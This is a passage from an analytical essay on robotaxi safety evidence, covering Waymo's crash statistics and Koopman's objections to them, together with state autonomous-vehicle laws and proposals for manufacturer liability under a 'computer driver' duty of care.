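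Besides invalidating earlier miles, a bad software update could cause many severe crashes at once, because every car in a fleet has the same computer driver. A power cut could also cause many severe crashes at once. The formula assumes that crashes don't cluster in this way. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a December 2025 exchange in which Koopman called a RAND paper containing such calculations "dated" because later work had explored their limits.

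One omission in the comparison makes robotaxis look worse. The national rate counts a death in a crash between two human drivers against the miles driven by both cars, but the robotaxi rate counts a death in a crash between a robotaxi and a human driver against only the robotaxi fleet's miles. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, according to Waymo, so the difference is not small.

### Waymo's record

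By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, more than the 222 million in the calculation. That would be enough only if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars, whoever was to blame. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman complains that people say "no fatal crashes" when they mean "no at-fault fatal crashes".

When Waymo published its data through December 2025, it did not report deaths separately and wrote that it had too few miles for a statistically significant result on them. Koopman's 2023 statement about deaths therefore still holds, although Waymo now has roughly a hundred times the mileage that any company had then.

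Injuries, by contrast, are common enough to count. Over the 170.7 million miles to December 2025, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.90 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 92% fewer, and crashes that deployed any vehicle's air bag were 83% fewer. Waymo's latest peer-reviewed paper, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles, and the company applies the same methods to the newer data. Waymo (2026) estimated in September that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes, and gave reductions of 93% for those involving pedestrians and 86% for those involving cyclists.

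The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, over roughly 50 million miles, the institute counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Austin was an exception, judging by the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), though Waymo's own figures for Austin are about as good as those for its other cities.

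### Koopman's objections in 2026

Koopman calls Waymo's claims "overstated" and adds that even if they were true, they would not apply to other companies. He is clearly right that they would not carry over, since a rival's robotaxi has different software. His several arguments that the claims are overstated, which he set out again in September 2026, are much stronger against claims about deaths than against the injury results.

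Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software because dividing them up would weaken the statistics. This is a serious problem for deaths, since no single version is likely to drive hundreds of millions of miles, but it matters less for injuries. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, in which human drivers would have had some 390 injury crashes at the earlier rate. Its estimate of crashes prevented rose by 297 over those miles, close to the earlier pace, so the newer software can't be dramatically worse. But this doesn't show that the next update will be safe, or that the cars will do as well in a city with snow, which Waymo's results don't cover.

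According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's staff remotely helped its cars in California about once every 200 miles in the third quarter of 2026. The injury results are still valid for the service as it runs, with people helping, but they can't be credited to the computer alone. Extrapolating them to a much larger fleet is also risky, because many cars may need help at the same moment. Yoshida and Koopman cite a blackout that stranded robotaxis across a city when there weren't enough people to help them.

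Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the same quarter had no rider aboard. An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver, so some of the reduction in injuries must come from empty vehicles and not from better driving. The same would be true of deaths. But empty vehicles can't explain most of the reduction. Even if all of Waymo's injury crashes had happened on miles with a rider, the rate for those miles would be about 1.4 per million at California's latest share of empty miles, still far below 3.90. Air bags also deploy in empty cars, and crashes in which they deployed fell by about as much as injuries did. Having no rider aboard also doesn't protect pedestrians.

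Koopman doubts the figures for human drivers, especially those from the pandemic years. Waymo compares its cars with human driving in the same areas and leaves out motorways, which partly answers the objection about road types. It does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that increase, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 73%. The human rate would have to be more than five times too high to eliminate the advantage. Koopman's objection therefore casts doubt on the exact percentage but does not reverse the result. The insurers' lower figure is a reason to take the objection seriously. For deaths, the objection could reverse the result, because the margin is unknown and halving the human rate would double the miles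 needed for a comparison.

A robotaxi that stops in the road or brakes for no reason may cause a crash between other people. This is Koopman's best objection to Waymo's injury results. Waymo counts the crash if someone hits its car, but not if the other vehicles hit only each other, because police data on human drivers leave out vehicles that nobody touched. Waymo's improvement is also smallest for rear-end injury crashes, where one would expect sudden braking to matter. These fell by only 44% and make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. The figures do not show how many of them began with a robotaxi braking for no reason. Koopman's proposed reports on hard braking would help to show this. NHTSA's order already covers crashes that a robotaxi contributes to without being touched, so researchers could start by adding those to Waymo's count.

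## State laws: local control and who answers for a crash

NHTSA collects crash reports, but states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and state courts mostly decide who pays when one hurts somebody. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that companies can shop for a state with favourable rules. He said a growing number of states require little more than paperwork and proof of insurance for testing. A company that then goes about a year without a major crash can probably remove the safety driver. By April 2026, 26 states allowed full deployment, according to MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026).

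He also objects that the industry has lobbied for state laws that deflect blame from manufacturers, and that many states stop their cities from acting. Laws in Texas, Pennsylvania and California support these criticisms to different degrees.

### Texas, Pennsylvania and California

In 2025 the Texas Legislature rewrote the state's law with *S.B. No. 2807*, which requires a company to get state authorisation before it runs driverless vehicles commercially. The company must state in writing that each vehicle can obey traffic law, complies with federal law, carries a recording device, can bring itself to a stop if its software fails, and is registered and insured. It must also file a plan that tells police and firefighters how to deal with the vehicles. The Department of Motor Vehicles "shall approve" a complete application, and the authorisation never expires. The requirement became enforceable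 on May 28, 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, and the department opened a public complaint process within days.

Nobody tests how the car drives, so "paperwork and insurance" is a fair description. Texas gained a way to take dangerous cars off the road, but it is slow. The department must find that a vehicle is in an unsafe condition and that its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury, and then give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem. Yet it can suspend a company immediately for failing to update its documents. Cities may not regulate the vehicles.

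Koopman is based in Pennsylvania, where a bill on automated vehicles was introduced in January 2022. *Comments on PA SB-965 Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), an unsigned blog post that appears to be his, called the bill "worse than doing nothing". The post pointed out, for example, that the bill set $5 million of insurance as a maximum, so a company could arguably comply with one dollar. The bill also exempted automated vehicles from rules addressed to a human driver. Since Pennsylvania puts the duty to yield to a fire engine on the driver, a driverless car might not have had to yield. The post conceded that some of this was probably bad drafting, and a committee amended the bill within days.

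Act 130, which Pennsylvania enacted that November, lets a company certify itself and then operate without a safety driver (Walters and Watkins, *PA Governor Signs Autonomous Vehicle Bill, Paving the Way for Commercial Deployment*, 2022). The act still bars cities from writing their own rules for automated vehicles. Cities keep their ordinary powers over traffic as long as they do not "specifically burden or discriminate against" these vehicles (Justia, *2023 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes*, 2023). Pittsburgh can therefore close a street to all traffic during a festival, but not to robotaxis alone.

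California is stricter. Its 2012 law already imposed extra oversight on cars with nobody in the driver's seat, according to the National Academies' *NCHRP Web-Only Document 253, Vol. 1*, and companies there need state permits to test and deploy them. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise showed regulators a video of the first impact but did not mention the dragging, according to Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. If Texas had relied on the safety provisions of its new law, it would have had to give Cruise time to fix the problem before suspending its operations.

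Even so, Koopman complained in 2023 that California did not require autonomous vehicles to meet any industry safety standard. Its police also had no way to ticket a driverless car. A newer law, Assembly Bill 1777, lets police cite the manufacturer. *Robots Under Arrest*, a paper from the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, recommends the law as a model for other states.

### San Francisco's fire hoses

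Koopman cites San Francisco in 2023 as an example of what goes wrong when a state denies its cities a say over robotaxis. The fire department had logged dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed it, but city officials could do nothing because state law left the matter to the state. Koopman thought the city should have been able to keep robotaxis at least two blocks from any fire or police response, and out of fire station driveways, until the companies solved the problem.

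A company could probably comply quite easily by marking the area as closed on its cars' maps, if the city sent it the addresses. The rule would also have to single out robotaxis. Human drivers who come upon a fire can understand a firefighter waving them away, so a two-block ban on everyone would inconvenience thousands of people who cause no trouble. Pennsylvania's compromise leaves cities only the rules that treat all vehicles alike, so it would not satisfy Koopman.

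San Francisco had another such problem in December 2025, when Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock during a power cut because the company's remote staff couldn't keep up. But as Smith points out, a federal advisory committee had warned of almost exactly this a year earlier, so people didn't need local knowledge to foresee it. California could have acted on the warning without giving the city any new power.

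Koopman would let cities bar testing near schools, churches and festivals, restrict cars in response to local hazards, and stop reckless or disruptive operations. States would keep control of their traffic laws, and both cities and states could ticket computer drivers. He would also let states license computer drivers and revoke the licence for reckless driving. This is in tension with the comments on the Pennsylvania bill, which called treating the software as a licensed driver "an exceptionally bad idea" because a driving test can't establish its safety and the software might be updated the next day. The two positions are compatible if the licence exists mainly so that states can revoke it, and the industry's standards provide the evidence of safety.

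### Would fifty sets of rules block a national service?

Companies and their supporters answer that local rules would make a national service impossible. The Heritage Foundation's *Paving the Way for Autonomous Vehicles* calls for a national market so that companies can gain economies of scale and start-ups can compete. The SELF DRIVE Act's preemption clause reflects the same concern.

Koopman calls the patchwork of state laws "largely self-inflicted" because, he says, manufacturers lobbied in state after state to make somebody else the responsible party and got a different result in each. This is a good reply about liability, but it doesn't explain why states have different permit rules. Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, offers a better defence of those. Some companies prefer California for its certainty and others prefer Texas for its flexibility. Waymo, the largest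 operator, has gone to both, so the differences evidently haven't stopped it. A start-up with few lawyers has a stronger complaint, as does a trucking company whose vehicles cross several states in a day.

Smith also doubts that preemption would bring certainty, since courts would spend years working out what it covered. The Supreme Court has decided two cases in which a federal standard let carmakers choose between types of restraint. It barred a crash victim's suit over a missing airbag in one but allowed a suit over a missing shoulder belt in the other.

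City rules are harder to defend on these grounds than state rules, because there could be hundreds of them. A state could reduce the burden by writing a standard set of restrictions, such as the two-block rule, and letting each city choose which ones to apply. Koopman's proposal would give cities more freedom than that, and he doesn't say how a company would keep track of their rules.

### Five principles for a state law

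In February 2022, Koopman and Widen (2022), in *Five Principles for Regulation of Highly Automated Vehicles*, set out what a better law should contain. William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami. They argued that jobs and economic growth alone are not a fair exchange for using public roads as a testing ground. Their principles are:

- Safety: a company commits to driving "substantially better" than the average unimpaired human, says how it measures this, and follows its industry's standards. Federal, state and local regulators can all call a temporary halt after a worrying event.
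- Responsibility for loss: the company owes the public a duty of care and carries insurance of at least $11.6 million per person, the federal government's 2020 figure for the statistical value of a life. A victim can collect the full amount from one defendant, who then recovers any shares that others owe.
- Transparency: the company publishes its crash data and its plans, including where and when it will test. If it can't show that its cars drive substantially better than people, it must disclose that it is exposing the public to harm now in the hope of benefits later.
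- Inclusion: the company addresses the concerns of emergency crews, road workers and others whom its cars affect, and cities can limit operations by time and place.
- Non-discrimination: the company does not concentrate testing in low-income neighbourhoods unless it offsets the added risk, for instance by using two safety drivers.

The insurance requirement is more than twice the $5 million in Pennsylvania's draft bill, and it applies to each person hurt instead of each crash. The safety requirement is harder to apply. A company that has just begun testing can't prove that its cars are substantially better than a sober driver, and even Waymo can't yet prove this for deaths. In practice, most companies would have had to make the disclosure about harm now and benefits later.

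### Who pays when the computer runs a red light?

Koopman and Widen's later work centres on the duty of care. A person who owes this duty must act as a reasonable person would, with regard for others' safety, and is negligent if they don't. This raises the question of who is responsible when a computer is driving. Texas now makes the automated driving system itself the "operator" of the vehicle, where its earlier law named the system's owner. Traffic tickets go to the vehicle's owner or the authorised company, but the statute doesn't settle who compensates an injured pedestrian. The system can't pay because software has no money, a point Widen makes about similar laws outside Texas in the Center for Auto Safety's *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*.

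In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver", so that an injured person could bring an ordinary negligence claim against the manufacturer for the way its computer drove. In 2022 they had put the duty on whoever operated the vehicle. The manufacturer is a better choice, because an owner who presses a button can't improve the software. Koopman's summary, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023), specifies that the computer is compared with a reasonable driver, which is a higher standard than an average driver.

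Suppose a robotaxi runs a red light and hits a pedestrian in a marked crosswalk, breaking her leg. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $80,000.

If she can only claim under product liability, she has to show that the robotaxi was defective. Cowan (2026), a plaintiffs' lawyer, explains in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases* that in California she could argue either that it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweighed the benefits. Either way, her lawyer has to decide whether the product is, say, the whole driving system or just the sensors and software. The company holds the evidence and will probably call much of it a trade secret. She may also need engineers to explain why a machine-learning system failed to respond to a red light. If they charge $150,000, she loses money even if she wins. Koopman thinks such a claim is rarely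 worth bringing for anything short of a death or a life-altering injury.

Under the proposal, the injured person has to prove that the car ran a red light, hit her and caused her injuries. Camera footage might be enough. A driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is automatically negligent, a rule known as negligence per se. Nobody needs to find the fault in the software, just as nobody needs to find out why a human driver missed the light.

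The manufacturer can still use a driver's usual defences. If the pedestrian had stepped out against her own signal and the jury found her 20% at fault, she would receive $64,000 in a state that divides damages by fault. But Koopman and Widen write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide", so Waymo's low injury rate would not be a defence in this case.

The proposal has a precedent of sorts. A motorcyclist sued GM for negligence after a collision with one of Cruise's cars, and GM admitted in its reply that the car owed other road users a duty of care. The case settled, so no court ruled on the point.

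Koopman wants to end forced arbitration, in which a customer agrees in advance to take any claim to a private arbitrator instead of to court. He argues that it lowers what companies pay for each injury and keeps defects from the public. Waymo's terms bind its account holders to arbitration, even for injuries, according to Cowan. They are also written to cover a guest on someone else's ride, though a court might not enforce that. The pedestrian can go to court if she has no Waymo account. Without a ban on forced arbitration, the new duty of care would help people outside the robotaxi much more than its regular riders.

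### Objections to a new duty of care

The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) opposed a bill that would assign liability for both defects and negligent operation. It argued that judges can adapt existing law, that there is no evidence of a gap in that law, and that legislators should wait until litigation reveals one. But litigation may never reveal a gap if companies settle the difficult cases, as GM did, and lawyers turn away the small ones.

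A better version of this objection is that negligence law already reaches these companies. Cowan advises lawyers to sue Waymo for negligence now, based on what its people did, such as supervising remote staff badly or ignoring earlier incidents. Smith goes further and treats the company itself as the driver, acting through its software and its staff. If courts agreed, they could reach Koopman and Widen's result without a new legal category, and the same rule would cover mistakes by remote staff. Still, a statute would settle the matter sooner, because Cowan's approach requires a lawyer to search company records and no legislature has told courts to adopt Smith's.

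Some scholars think that product liability should take over. Robert Rabin of Stanford expects a shift towards it as human error causes fewer crashes, according to Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*. Holding a robotaxi to the standard of a human driver could be too lenient. Koopman says in the Center for Auto Safety's podcast that, according to Cruise's own report, its robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian in 2023 only by reacting at computer speed. A reasonable human might therefore not be liable for the impact, although this reasoning does not cover the dragging afterwards. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability available for cases like this, but most everyday crashes are simpler.

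Strict manufacturer liability may also limit competition. Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor argued in 2012 that it could leave smaller companies unable to get insurance, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*. The newsletter disagrees and proposes denying a permit to any company that does not accept full liability while its system is driving. Koopman and Widen propose a narrower rule, under which the manufacturer pays only when the computer drives worse than a reasonable person would. A small company with a careful computer driver should be able to insure against that liability.

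### When a human is supposed to be watching

Deciding who answers for a crash is easier when the car is empty or the passengers are in the back. When a Level 3 car hands control to a human, Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, would protect that person from blame for part of the handover, to avoid making them a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure. When the press reported that Mercedes-Benz would accept responsibility for its Level 3 system, Koopman pointed out that the company had accepted liability only for product defects, which the law already imposed on it. Changing Lanes had believed the reports and credits him with the correction.

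At Level 2 the human is always responsible, and most state laws on autonomous vehicles do not apply. Koopman argued in *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) that companies were exploiting this by testing autonomous vehicles on public roads under a Level 2 label. He wanted states to distinguish test vehicles from finished features that resemble cruise control, and to require companies to follow SAE J3018 when testing. The comments on the Pennsylvania bill suggested, as one dividing line, that a Level 2 system should not be able to turn at intersections.

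The loophole exists because a system's level depends on what its manufacturer intends, which an inspector can't see. A car that crosses the country without any help is still Level 2 if the manufacturer says a human must supervise it. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman warns that the supervisor might even be in an office, watching ten cars at once. Texas's new permits apply only to vehicles capable of Level 4 or 5, so a company could try to avoid them by passing off such a fleet as Level 2. It would still have to satisfy the ordinary rules on licensed drivers. Koopman would regulate any car as autonomous if someone can control its movement remotely, whatever the manufacturer calls it. Remote control is much easier to check than intent, but this rule could also cover an ordinary car whose owner can move it out of a parking space by phone.

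He is just as critical of how the law treats a human supervisor inside the car, because the supervisor becomes less useful as the system improves. If a system stops at half of all stop signs, its driver will stay ready to brake. If it has stopped at 999 in a row, she will probably no longer be watching for stop signs by the thousandth. Someone whose mind has wandered can need tens of seconds to work out what is happening, and a car at 40 mph covers about 180 metres in ten seconds.

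After a crash that investigators blame on inattention, Koopman would therefore ask whether the car detected the inattention. If it didn't, its monitoring system contributed to the crash. A car that did detect it should have warned the driver, driven more cautiously and eventually stopped. He would also treat any faulty behaviour by the car that an ordinary person couldn't correct in time, such as a sudden swerve, as a design defect. As a legal rule, this would come close to presuming a defect whenever an inattentive driver crashed with the system on, and the manufacturer would have to show that its monitoring had worked.

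Such a rule would change who has to prove what, and juries have disagreed about these cases. One jury blamed the driver in a suit over Tesla's Autopilot, and a lawyer in the case told the Daily Journal that a product defect is "a much heavier load to carry" than negligence. Another jury heard a case about a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a driver using Autopilot went through a stop sign, killed Naibel Benavides and badly injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 it found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla owed $243 million, including punitive damages. Smith notes that the victims could sue only because they weren't Tesla customers bound to arbitrate, and that Tesla acknowledged having key data only after an independent expert had recovered them from the car.

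Drivers might take less care if they expected the carmaker to pay for a crash. Some already fool the monitoring with weights on the steering wheel, and others use the system to get home drunk. Koopman accepts that no design will stop everyone and asks carmakers to make a reasonable effort. The law could also keep the driver partly liable. Burke Robertson (2024) expects the carmaker to bear primary liability when a driver can't retake control in time, perhaps reduced for the driver's own fault. Carmakers might respond by withdrawing some features. Koopman would not mind much, since he regards automated steering as a convenience that has never been shown to improve safety.
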